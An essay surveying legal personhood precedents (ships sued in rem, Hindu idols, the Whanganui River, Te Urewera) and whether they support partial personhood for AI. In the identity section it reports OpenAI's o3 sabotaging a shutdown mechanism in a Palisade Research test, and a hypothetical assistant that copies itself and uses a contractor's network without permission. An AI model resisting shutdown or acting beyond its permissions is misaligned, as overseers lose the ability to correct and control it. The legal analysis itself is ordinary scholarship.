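# Corporations, ships, idols and rivers as precedents for partial AI personhood

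## What a legal person is, and how the comparison with AI works

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Every human being is one from birth. Companies, universities and states are legal persons too, and courts or legislatures have given the same status, or something close to it, to Hindu idols and, in New Zealand, to the Whanganui River and Te Urewera, a former national park. Maritime courts let a creditor sue a ship. Since at least the early 1990s, legal scholars have asked whether an AI system could also be a legal person, perhaps with only a few rights and duties.

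Lawyers distinguish two kinds of legal person. A natural person is a human being, with basic rights that the state recognises and cannot grant or withdraw at will. A juristic person, such as a company, is created by law, and a legislature can widen, narrow or withdraw its rights. Some writers call juristic persons "artificial" or "fictional" persons.

A person can hold a right without being able to exercise it. A baby, for example, can inherit a house. In many civil-law countries, whose private law rests on a written code, she owns it outright, but only a guardian may sell it or sue a neighbour who damages it. She also formally owes the property tax, but Visa Kurki argues in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that the duty to pay really falls on the guardian, since nobody expects an infant to do anything. If the guardian changes, the duty passes to the new one, and the baby still owns the house.

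A company can likewise own a warehouse, sign a lease and go to court, but someone, usually a director, has to act for it. A dependent legal person is one that, like the baby and the company, can act in law only through someone else. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, however, uses "dependent" only for an in-between stage. His example is a Finnish 15-year-old, who may join a religious community on her own initiative but needs her custodians' written consent.

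He also separates passive from active personhood. An entity has passive personhood if the law protects or benefits it, and active personhood if it performs legal acts, such as making contracts, and is legally responsible for them. Infants have only passive personhood, while adults of sound mind have both.

### One status or a bundle

Most lawyers have defined a legal person as anything that holds rights or duties, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View. Some versions require both rights and duties, while another, common in civil-law countries, requires only the capacity to hold them. Under all of these definitions, you learn very little about how the law treats something from the fact that it is a legal person.

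Kurki's own theory, the bundle view, makes personhood a cluster of separable elements, much as many lawyers understand ownership. On the passive side the elements include:

- protection of life, liberty and body
- the ability to own property and to benefit from contracts
- immunity from being someone else's property
- standing in court, and recognition as the victim of a crime

The active elements are the competence to make contracts and perform other legal acts without a representative, and responsibility in criminal and civil law. No single element is essential. Humans and companies have nearly all of them, and something with only one or two is not a legal person, or is one only for a limited purpose. In these terms, partial personhood means having some elements of the bundle but not others.

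The best evidence for the bundle view comes from cases that the single test classifies badly. Slaves in the American South were property for most purposes, but criminal courts held them responsible for crimes and they could appeal convictions. Animals' legal protections amount to rights on one leading theory of rights, but hardly anyone calls animals legal persons. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, adds a hypothetical Robot Welfare Act that forbids cruelty to household robots that people believe can feel pain. If the robots have morally important interests, the Act gives them a right. The Orthodox View would then make them legal persons, even though their owners could still sell them.

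A Virginia statute gives small delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki reads the phrase as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots, and points out that the same statute also refers to the rights of bicycles. A driver who crushed one of the robots would presumably owe compensation to its owner.

Kurki admits that the bundle view draws no sharp line between persons and everything else. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has proposed keeping a single test but making it stricter, so that a legal person is whatever holds fundamental rights. For AI, though, the lack of a sharp line partly helps, because it replaces one yes-or-no question with several smaller ones. Kurki asks how far an AI's assets and debts are separate from its owner's, whether anyone can cancel its contracts, and whether its harmful acts count as its own or its owner's.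 A bank's trading program ranks lowest on all three, since it trades with the bank's money and every trade binds the bank. An AI with its own funds, whose contracts a human could undo the next day, would rank somewhere in the middle.

A New York court stated the rival, all-or-nothing view in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015). The Nonhuman Rights Project had asked for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to justify a detention, on behalf of Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees used in locomotion research at Stony Brook University. It wanted the court to treat them as persons for this one purpose, as the law treats companies as persons for others. Justice Barbara Jaffe wrote that, for purposes of establishing rights, the law presently sorts entities in a "simple, binary, 'all-or-nothing' fashion" into persons, who have rights and duties, and things, which have neither. She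 also agreed with an outside brief that companies owe their personhood to the humans who compose them, and the petition failed.

Jaffe's opinion is weaker support for the all-or-nothing view than that sentence suggests. A few paragraphs later she notes that New York lets a pet be the beneficiary of a trust, and she calls the question of who counts as a legal person "largely context-specific, and not necessarily consistently made". Her word "presently" also limits the description to how judges classify things now, which doesn't rule out a legislature classifying them differently.

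### The argument from precedent

The case for giving AI partial personhood often starts from examples like the river and the company. "Precedent" here means an example to reason from and not a ruling that binds a court. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The law has given selected rights and duties to things that have no mind.
2. It did so to solve practical problems, such as a defendant out of reach or a group that needs to own property as one.
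3. AI systems, above all AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little human direction, pose similar problems.
4. So the law may give AI systems a selected bundle of rights and duties.

An opponent can deny that the idol or the river itself holds the rights. Or she can accept the history but deny that AI is similar, arguing that the earlier arrangements worked because people acted for the legal person.

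The word "may" in the conclusion also covers three different claims: that the law can do this, that it should, and that some particular set of rights and duties is the right one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, has little doubt that a state could give AI systems some kind of personality, and he expects that other states would then recognise it. He doubts that the law should do so. He treats being a legal person as a yes-or-no matter, but thinks the rights and duties it carries fall on a spectrum. Kurki sees tighter limits on what the law can do, because he thinks that only sentient beings, organised groups and perhaps AI systems can be legal persons. He therefore denies that idols and rivers are legal persons, even where a statute grants them that status.

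In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman replies that scholars overstate the gaps in present liability law, and that damages awarded against a machine that owns nothing could not be collected. Personhood would also give makers and users a reason to shift risk onto the machine. Commerce does not need it either, because trading algorithms already make contracts on behalf of existing persons. It is hard to say what the new person would be, because there is no clear line between AI systems and ordinary software, and one system may run in many places at once. Chesterman distinguishes AI systems from companies, which are made up of human beings rather than just made by them.

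In 2020 Chesterman accepted that practical reasons could justify personhood for AI, though they did not require it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, is blunter, arguing that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm.

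The empty award and the shifting of risk are objections to a badly chosen bundle of rights and duties. Requiring every AI person to carry capital or insurance would partly answer them, though Chesterman suspects that personhood would then be a formality on top of an insurance scheme. Whatever the bundle, it would still be difficult to say which piece of software is the person.

### Two general positions

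*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, October 2025), written by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, makes the broadest version of the argument from precedent. It defines personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". The entity's responsibilities are what it owes others, and its rights are what others owe it. "Addressable" means that people can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it bear consequences, as they can with a human who has a name and a body or a company with a registered office. An AI might become addressable through a public register or a cryptographic identity.

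Leibo and colleagues propose splitting up the bundle of rights and duties. They take the idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose research on property showed that a community can give someone the right to use land without the right to sell it. Their two models are the ship, which a court can arrest to satisfy a claim, and the Whanganui River, to which people owe care. They compare the ship to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies and then does harm. They compare the river to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, which her descendants might come to regard as an ancestor. Each AI would get a different bundle, and nobody would first have to settle whether either was conscious.

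Leibo and colleagues say their view resembles Kurki's, but it goes further. Kurki thinks a thing's nature limits whether it can be a legal person at all, whereas Leibo and colleagues think a community decides and that its decision should be judged by how useful it is. Much then depends on the facts of each case, because an arrangement that was useful for ships is a good model for software only if courts can do to software what they do to ships.

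In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that juristic and natural personhood are mutually exclusive kinds, and they reject the idea that lawmakers can choose freely from a single set of rights. The law creates a juristic person and can dissolve it, but it only recognises a natural person, who already exists. "Giving rights" to an AI could therefore mean either of two acts. The state could create a juristic person connected with the AI and choose the rights that suit the state's purposes, or it could recognise the AI as a natural person, in which case the AI's rights would depend on what it deserves.

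They treat a suit against a ship or cargo as a way to reach absent or unknown owners, which gives the ship no standing. With rivers and idols, the juristic person is an arrangement of human beings who have duties towards the object. Animals remain objects, even where welfare laws protect them. On this account, every precedent is either a juristic person or no person at all. Lawmakers also cannot give an AI something like company status and upgrade it later, because a company cannot become a natural person however many rights it gains.

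This argument does not rule out AI personhood. Alexander and colleagues compare the options by how consistent each would leave the law as a whole. They conclude that AI systems as of 2025 should stay objects and, tentatively, that some future systems with sufficiently human-like capabilities might merit natural personhood, with rights that a state could not withdraw for convenience. They use "natural" as the opposite of "conventional", so being manufactured would not disqualify a machine. If they are right, ships and rivers are the wrong precedents for that status.

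Kurki and Alexander and colleagues draw different conclusions from American slavery. The law treated enslaved people as property in the market but as persons in criminal court. Kurki cites this as evidence that someone can have some elements of legal personhood without others, while Alexander and colleagues cite it as evidence that mixed statuses make the law incoherent and do not last. Both can be right, since Kurki is describing what the law did and Alexander and colleagues are judging whether it was tenable. Their division between juristic persons, such as companies, and human beings is less strict than the all-or-nothing view. A juristic person can have very few rights, so they leave room for AI to have partial personhood of that kind, but they rule out a status halfway between a company's and a human being's.

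### Whether the examples persuade people

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues tested whether reading about non-human rights-holders changes what people think of rights for AI. They recruited 1,270 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants rated 11 possible rights for future AI programs or robots on a five-point scale, scored from −2 to 2. Each participant then read one of four randomly assigned sets of information cards and rated the rights again. Reading the cards took about a minute and a half on average.

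| What the cards described | Participants | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human entities that hold rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River | 306 | 0.440 |
| The concept of legal personhood, and that it does not require being human | 296 | 0.278 |
| Scholars' disagreement about the requirements for personhood | 286 | 0.143 |
| Humans who had or have limited rights: women, slaves, children | 382 | 0.127 |

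Hedges' g measures a change relative to the spread of the answers, and 0.440 is a moderate effect. The average rating rose by 0.408 points in the group that read about non-human entities. The largest rises were for the rights to sue and be sued (0.598), to enter contracts (0.582) and to hold assets (0.546), which are the ordinary powers of a company. But across the whole sample, no right's average rating moved from disagreement to agreement. Participants had favoured only one right from the start, protection against cruel treatment.

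No group answered twice without reading any cards, so some of the shift may come from answering the same questions again or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. Neither effect easily explains why one set of cards shifted people's answers about three times as much as another. A smaller sample of 164 people, chosen to match the US population, ranked the rights in a similar order. Lima and colleagues concede that their cards lean somewhat towards AI rights and say researchers should repeat the study as the technology advances.

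The experiment measures persuasion, not whether the argument from precedent is sound. A participant could learn that a river holds rights and become more open to robots signing contracts without considering who signs on the river's behalf.

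## Ships that are sued in their own name

The ship has the narrowest status of the precedents that scholars compare with AI. It owns nothing and is someone's property, but in countries with an English legal tradition a creditor can sue it. Lawyers call this an action in rem (against a thing), as opposed to an action in personam (against a person). *Bring the vessel to court* (Corcione, 2013) quotes the English judge George Jessel, who said in 1881 that a claimant could get judgment against a ship "without a single person being named from the beginning to end".

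### From arrest to sale

In England the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Someone with a claim connected to the ship, for example over a collision or unpaid wages, files it against the ship. Selling the ship after that does not defeat the claim.
2. The court issues a warrant of arrest. Nobody may move the ship, which now serves as security for the claim.
3. The owner can come to court and deposit security to get the ship back. By appearing he accepts the court's authority over him personally, so if the ship is worth less than the claim, the claimant can pursue his other assets.
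4. If the owner stays away, the court can sell the ship. Mortgage lenders and other creditors can join in, and their claims move from the ship to the sale money. The claimant collects only what remains after the claims that rank ahead of his.

The judgment binds everyone with an interest in the ship, including people who took no part in the case.

Ships move and their owners are often abroad. To sue an owner personally, a claimant may first need the court's permission to serve papers in another country. Leibo and colleagues add that the owner may be hiding behind a chain of shell companies in a state that won't cooperate. But the ship can be arrested while it is in the harbour, and it earns nothing while under arrest.

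Civil-law countries get a similar result without an action in rem. A French court can arrest a ship because it belongs to the debtor, even if the debt has nothing to do with the ship.

### Offender or route to the owner

In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the ship itself as the wrongdoer. The brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, carrying a cannon, pistols and daggers, as was usual for such a trip. Within weeks its captain, Joseph Nunez, began attacking other vessels without provocation. When they reached Bahia, in Brazil, the crew reported the attacks to the American consul, and a U.S. warship seized the brig. Everyone accepted that the owners, a New York firm, had known nothing about the attacks, but they still lost the brig under an 1819 piracy statute. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treats the vessel "as the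 offender" whatever its owner did, because this is "the only adequate means" of suppressing such wrongs or compensating the victims.

Story did not think that the brig had a mind. He quoted Chief Justice John Marshall's earlier remark that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" and that a ship acts through its crew and master. The firm lost the brig despite being innocent, but the Court returned its cargo, because the statute did not mention cargo and Story saw no policy that required innocent owners to lose it.

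The case was about forfeiture, which is a penalty, but Story added that a ship can also be held liable for collisions, as "the best and surest pledge" for compensation. A pledge is property that secures a debt, so the phrase makes the ship sound more like collateral than an offender.

English law has settled on that second reading, in which the suit is a procedure for reaching the owner. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997 and reported in 1998. A fire had broken out on a ship carrying munitions from Sweden to India. According to *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, the cargo owners first sued in personam in India over the part that never arrived, then brought an action in rem in England for damage to the whole cargo. A British statute bars a second suit between the same parties once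 a foreign court has decided the claim. The cargo owners argued that the parties were different because the defendant in England was a ship.

According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, the Indian court had awarded about £7,200, while the English claim was for about £2.6 million. The Lords held that the shipowner had been the real defendant all along, and the English claim failed. The claimants had served their papers on a sister ship of the one that caught fire, which makes sense only if the claim is against the owner rather than the ship itself.

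In *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa* (2024), the UK Supreme Court quotes an earlier judgment by Lord Wilberforce to the same effect. He said that "in rem" describes "the procedural advantages available as regards service, arrest and enforcement", and that a suit that gets past its first stages is also against the owner. The 2024 claim was itself against a cargo, 2,364 bars of silver that salvors had raised from a wreck in the Indian Ocean, and the dispute was about whether South Africa, which owned the silver, was immune from suit.

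American courts kept the older reading. In 2013, Corcione described the United States as virtually alone in doing so. He also thinks the House of Lords went too far, because it set aside the maritime lien, a claim that stays with a ship when the ship changes hands. A buyer who did nothing wrong can lose the ship to such a claim, which is hard to explain if the suit is only a way to reach the debtor. But a mortgage can also stay on a house after a sale without making the house the borrower.

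### An AI agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues apply the idea of the ship as defendant to a self-funding AI agent, which might manipulate a market or make a supply chain fail years after its owner's death. If volunteers around the world wrote its code, the victims may not find any developer to blame either. Like Story, they argue from necessity that such an agent should have a form of legal personhood, so that a court could seize the money it runs on or "arrest" its core software.

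Alexander and colleagues see a suit against a thing only as a way to reach absent or unknown owners, and deny that it makes the thing a person. American courts have heard such suits against wine, in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), and against 11¼ dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", in 1941. The wine case let the court decide who should possess the casks, but did not make the casks responsible for anything. Medieval law may have been different, since people sometimes believed that an object that had caused harm contained an evil spirit.

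This reply fits English law well, but it fits American law less well. In 1902 the US Supreme Court wrote that a newly launched ship "acquires a personality of her own", can make contracts and is liable for her obligations. Even in that passage, which Corcione uses as his epigraph, the ship can sue only in her owner's name.

The proposal for AI doesn't seem to need personhood. To compensate the victims, a court needs power over the agent's money and computers, and a rule about who gets paid first. A legislature could supply both while leaving the agent an object, like the wine. When an owner dies, property usually passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state, so it still has an owner. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the dispute is only about a word, because by personhood they mean little more than being identifiable and open to sanctions. But the word could still affect who pays.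 A power to seize the agent's assets leaves a surviving owner or developer liable for the rest of the damage, whereas a new legal person might become the only debtor.

### Finding an owner for ownerless AI

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) would use property law instead. He gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the fees. It would keep running even if the record of who owns it disappeared. An agent could also create other agents with no trace of their origin, or a creator could deliberately remove the link between themselves and an agent to avoid tax and liability.

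If people can trace an AI to its creator, Fagan would give it to the creator, under the rule that the owner of a cow owns her calf. Ownership of an untraceable AI would depend on where it runs. If it runs on a server that only one firm uses, that firm would own it. If it runs in the cloud, it would belong to the first person to decrypt it and take custody, much as a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. The law would have to change to permit this, because cloud contracts and US computer-crime law now forbid breaking in. Governments or charities could pay a bounty for catching AI that is harmful or would cost more to catch than it is worth.

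Fagan considers personhood as an alternative and finds that it would not solve the problem of untraceable agents. An AI that was a legal person and owed its own taxes could, just like a human owner, create untraceable agents, have them do the work and secretly collect the money.

Fagan's own scheme has trouble with copies. Only one hunter can catch a particular elk, but two people can each decrypt a copy of the same program while a third copy keeps running. Fagan likes decryption as a test because a court can easily check whether someone controls the code, but when there are several copies, other people may control it too. A bounty might also tempt people to release agents in order to catch them.

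### Thin and thick identity

A ship has one hull, which is in one place at a time. It also has an entry in a register and a resale value, so a court official can find it, hold it and sell it. An AI agent may run on many machines in several countries, and it can copy itself or hand parts of a task to other agents.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show why it can be hard to say which AI a court should arrest. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs point to an agent with a build number that nobody recognises, and the small agents no longer exist.

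Arbel and colleagues distinguish two things the law would need to know. One is thin identity, which connects each action of an AI to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Establishing this connection is partly a matter of keeping records, but people will also hide it, since anyone who uses or builds AI agents is safer if nobody can trace the agents back to them. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than setting up a shell company.

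Thick identity separates AI agents from one another so that each unit the law recognises has lasting, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need it because making humans pay is not enough. The human may be dead, abroad or broke, or may have been unable to foresee what the agent would do. The law would then have to deter the agent itself, and a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with the agent's goals.

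They explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and may give Betty her own money before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

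Sorting software in this way is hard. Copies of one model may pursue different goals, and models from different companies may pursue the same goal. An agent's model, instructions and memory can all change until nothing of the original is left. Researchers also can't reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, so they have to infer them from behaviour.

In a July 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt told them that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care what happens to their copies. A response to prompt wording is weak evidence for that, but if they are right, arresting one copy of such a model would hardly deter it.

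Ship arrest deals mainly with thin identity, because an owner who wants his ship back has to come forward. It doesn't need thick identity, because it isn't meant to deter the ship itself. An ownerless AI agent has nobody to come forward for it, so a seizure can only collect money and switch off machines, unless the agent itself responds to the loss. Arbel and colleagues expect capable agents to respond, because an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. This is part of their case for the "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AIs would run.

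### What a seizure would recover

In an invented example, a ship worth 5 million causes 8 million of damage, and its owner does not appear in court. An AI agent with no known owner causes the same amount of damage, holds 200,000, and has copies running on servers abroad. The example leaves out legal costs, other creditors and any legal cap on the shipowner's liability.

| | Ship | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
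| Damage | 8 million | 8 million |
| Recovered by seizure | 5 million (62.5%) | 200,000 (2.5%) |
| Left unpaid | 3 million | 7.8 million |
| Who could owe the rest | The owner, if a court can reach him | Nobody known |
| What the seizure stops | The old owner's use of the ship | The copy that the court seizes |

Selling the agent's software would add little to the 200,000, because the buyer would get a program that is already running elsewhere. Copies with their own money and servers would keep running. But if every copy paid its server bills from the frozen account, they would all stop once the hosting companies cut them off, so the money may be a better target than the software. The court would have to be able to reach the money, though. A bank will obey an order to freeze an account, but only whoever holds the key can move cryptocurrency.

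## Hindu idols, the Whanganui River and Te Urewera, which act through guardians

A Hindu idol can own land, houses and jewellery, and can go to court over them. A human manager, called a shebait, looks after the idol and its property and normally brings its lawsuits. New Zealand has a similar arrangement for the Whanganui River and the forest of Te Urewera. The idols, the river and the forest all have more rights than a ship, which a creditor can sue but which owns nothing. Because they have these rights but can do nothing for themselves, they are the closest precedents for an AI that the law protects without letting it run its own affairs.

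### Idols and their managers

In the 1920s the Mullicks, a Calcutta family, went to court over where their idol should stay. An ancestor had set it up for family worship, and his heir had given it property and a home. The heir's sons took turns as shebait, the idol's manager, and one of them wanted to move it to his own house whenever his turn came. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), the Privy Council in London, then India's final court of appeal, held that the idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, not a movable object its keepers could dispose of. The shebait had powers like those of the manager of an infant heir's estate. The judges added that the family had to respect the idol's will about its location.

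An idol cannot say what it wants, so someone had to argue for its interests, and each brother was also arguing for himself. The Privy Council therefore sent the case back so that the idol could appear through a "next friend" with no stake in the dispute, meaning a person who conducts a lawsuit for someone who cannot, such as a child.

In *M Siddiq v Mahant Suresh Das* (2019), the Indian Supreme Court examined what an idol's legal personality consists of. The case concerned a site in Ayodhya where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born, and where a crowd demolished a sixteenth-century mosque in 1992. In one of the lawsuits, the deity and the birthplace itself both sued through a next friend. The Court accepted the deity as a legal person. It explained that when someone dedicates property to an idol, the law gives personality to the donor's religious purpose, which the idol embodies. The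 property therefore stays dedicated even if the idol breaks or disappears.

The Court refused to make the land a legal person. If it had, nobody else could have owned the land, and rival claims would have failed whatever the evidence. The deity's side won the site anyway, largely on evidence about who had used and possessed it, and the Court ordered the authorities to give the Muslim side five acres elsewhere.

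Declaring an existing AI model to be a person that nobody can own would cause the same problem. A bank that had accepted the model as collateral would lose its security without having done anything wrong. Giving an AI its own fund, as a donor does with an idol, would take nothing from anyone else.

Property rights also don't give an idol constitutional rights. The Sabarimala temple in Kerala kept out women aged 10 to 50 because its god, Ayyappa, is celibate. When the Supreme Court heard the case in 2018, a lawyer argued that the deity had a constitutional right to privacy. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who was in the majority, replied that a deity's limited rights as a juristic person did not give it constitutional rights. The Court ruled four to one that the temple had to admit the women.

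### A river and a forest in New Zealand

New Zealand's Parliament made Te Urewera and the Whanganui River legal persons to settle Māori claims against the Crown (the state). The Tūhoe people had lost much of their land through confiscation and Crown purchases, and in 1954 the government made much of Te Urewera, their forested homeland, a national park. Whanganui Māori had been petitioning and suing over their river since the 1870s. They regard it as an ancestor and one living whole, but the law had split it into bed, banks and water and given much of the bed to the Crown.

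Tūhoe wanted Te Urewera back, and the government would not hand over the title. Under the compromise, the land belongs to itself.

| | Te Urewera Act 2014 | Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 (Whanganui River) |
|---|---|---|
| What the new person owns | The land of the former national park | The parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned |
| Who acts for it | A board, at first half Tūhoe and half Crown appointees, later six to three | Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people, one nominated by Māori groups and one by the Crown |
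| Who answers for its liabilities | The board, with a limited exception | Te Pou Tupua |
| What the Act leaves alone | Public use, and the Crown's regime for minerals | Existing private property in the river, and rights to water, fish and wildlife |

Both Acts give the new person all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, but then limit them. For example, the Whanganui River doesn't own its water, and the power company that diverts some of its headwaters kept its existing rights. The settlement also included a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

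In March 2017, the same month that New Zealand passed its river Act, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand applied the idol cases to rivers. In *Mohd Salim v State of Uttarakhand*, it declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries to be juristic persons and appointed three officials as their guardians. *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (Kurki 2022) quotes the judges as saying that a juristic person "may be any entity, living inanimate, objects or things", if society's needs and faith call for it.

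Uttarakhand's government appealed. The rivers also run through other states, and the officials wanted to know whether they would have to pay when a flood killed someone. The Supreme Court stayed the ruling in July 2017. Kurki thinks it is absurd to hold a river responsible for a flood, because a river cannot intend or foresee anything, but he sees no problem with administrators paying the victims from the river's assets. The Whanganui River has assets and an office to manage them, but the Uttarakhand judges appointed guardians without giving the rivers any money.

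### A guardian for an AI

Lawmakers could copy this model for AI. They would list the interests to protect, give the AI some property and appoint a human or a board to act for it. The AI wouldn't have to sign contracts or answer for crimes.

Leibo and colleagues compare the AI built from a grandmother's diaries to the river in its role as an ancestor. Suppose this AI has a fund to pay for its servers. One grandson wants to move it to a cheaper model that would change how it talks, and another wants to delete it and split the money. The Mullicks had a similar quarrel, and a court could handle this one the same way, by appointing an outsider to argue for keeping the AI as it is.

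It is less clear whom the outsider would be protecting. Kurki holds that a passive legal person must be able to hold claims. If you have a claim, someone owes you a duty and wrongs you by breaking it. Only a sentient being, one with experiences and a point of view, has a stake in how others treat it. Sunshine is good for a plant much as petrol is good for a car, but neither minds going without. A river or an idol therefore can't hold a claim. Companies can, on his view, because they are groups of sentient people.

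According to Kurki, legislators cannot make a river something that can be owed duties just by decreeing it. He compares the river statutes to an article of the German commercial code under which a buyer who fails to return goods in time counts as having accepted them. The legal consequences are real, but the buyer hasn't accepted anything. In the same way, Parliament can create a set of rights and duties, name it Te Awa Tupua and appoint people to administer it, but he thinks those people owe their duties to the people and animals that depend on the river, not to the river itself. He doesn't object to the fiction, which may have symbolic value or persuade officials to take the river seriously.

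Oza (2026), in *Personification in Private Law*, defends the opposite view, that the law can personify rivers and idols even though they feel nothing. Oza argues that private law's rules about who exercises legal powers make personification possible, and that personification creates a new centre of decision-making. The Mullick case fits this description because the next friend was to speak for the idol and not for any of the brothers. But a charity's trustee also makes decisions that no donor or beneficiary controls, and Kurki could say that an idol is just a trust of that kind.

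The disagreement matters less for AI than it seems to. If an AI has no experiences, the grandmother's guardian is looking after the family's interests, and an ordinary trust could do that. If an AI does have experiences, it meets Kurki's condition, unlike a river. The better precedents would then be infants, whose guardians can wrong them, and perhaps animals. In February 2026 the Māori politician Teanau Tuiono introduced a bill in New Zealand to recognise whales as legal persons, according to Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026). Whales can suffer, so Kurki's objection to the river would not apply to them.

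Nobody has a reliable test for experience in machines, but Kurki doesn't exclude them for being artificial. The philosopher Paul Taylor had argued that a machine's goals are not its own because they come from its maker, and Kurki asks in a footnote whether a machine with randomly generated goals would then qualify. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would have any inner experience within ten years was 25 to 30 percent, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Given that estimate, a guardian with power to prevent easily avoidable harm might be worth having. Rivers and idols show that such a guardianship can work, but not that an AI needs one.

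### Humans behind the idol

Alexander and colleagues regard the legal person here as an arrangement of humans, not the idol or river. They add that AI has no comparable tradition. Worshippers and Māori communities had cared for the idols, the river and Te Urewera long before any court or parliament gave them a status, and these communities' customs established what the guardians should protect.

The best reply is that an idol need not be old. A Hindu family can install a new one and dedicate property to it, as the Mullicks' ancestor did, and it has the same legal status as an ancient one. A family could do the same with an AI. But the family with the idol can draw on centuries of practice in feeding, clothing and housing a god, while the guardian of the grandmother AI would have no such practice to consult on whether an upgrade preserves or replaces her. The founders could write instructions,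 but these would probably miss questions nobody had foreseen.

In *Legal Personality of Robots, Corporations, Idols and Chimpanzees* (2017), S. M. Solaiman uses idols to argue against personhood for robots. He writes mainly about industrial robots, which the law treats as products, and suspects that making them persons would free their makers and users from liability. He examines why companies and idols have legal personality and concludes that robots don't meet the requirements. People can act for an idol, whereas a robot would have to exercise its rights and perform its duties itself. The argument is weaker against a dependent AI, because a guardian would exercise its rights and perform its duties for it. His worry about liability remains, unless the law keeps the maker liable for harm whatever the AI's status.

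In *Tool or Colleague?*, the literary scholar Lisa Siraganian separates the case for trees from the case for AI. The legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed rights for forests and rivers in 1972, pointing out that trusts, companies, nation-states and ships already had them. Siraganian stresses that he wanted the law to help change how people think about nature, and that he was arguing about standing in court, not whether trees have human or moral qualities. His examples therefore don't apply to AI just because AI is also non-human. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) also treats the cases separately, arguing that the law has been too reluctant to give forests and rivers personhood while warning against extending corporate rights carelessly.

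Stone also argued on practical grounds, in Kurki's summary, that pollution may harm many people along a river without harming any one of them enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and that a single plaintiff can bring their interests together. The same could be true if the host of a community AI made it slightly worse for all of its thousands of users. But the users could also form an association and sue through it, without anyone having to decide what the AI is.

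### If the developer is the guardian

An AI's developer would be the obvious guardian because it knows the system best, but it would also have the most to gain from the post. Kurki imagines a corrupt elite that declares the Great Spaghetti Monster a god, appoints itself to speak for him and collects his government funding and tax breaks. A developer acting as guardian could tell a regulator that inspecting the model would violate the model's privacy. If it wanted to save money on servers, it could decide that the model did not object to being deleted.

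The Mullick case and the New Zealand Acts suggest two remedies. A court could appoint a guardian with no interest in the outcome, or two parties with different interests could each nominate a guardian, as the Crown and Māori groups do for the Whanganui River. Uttarakhand's choice of guardians was worse, because they were officials of governments that had failed to keep the rivers clean. Even an independent guardian would probably need the developer's staff to explain what the AI system was doing and whether a change would damage it.

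An AI could also talk to its guardian and, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari stresses, can act for itself. A river can't contradict Te Pou Tupua, but an AI might ask for more money or a different guardian. These requests might be evidence of what it needs, but they might also result from how the developer trained it. In that case, an independent guardian who deferred to them would be following the developer.

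### States that refuse personhood to AI and rivers together

Utah's HB 249 (2024) forbids any government body, including the courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, non-human animals and any other living thing that isn't human.

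Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Wake Forest Law Review, 2026) traces how this law and a similar 2022 law in Idaho came about. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and cited a river in Brazil and an elephant in New York. Opponents at the hearing wanted rights for the Great Salt Lake, and one cited a survey in which 60 percent of Utahns supported that approach.

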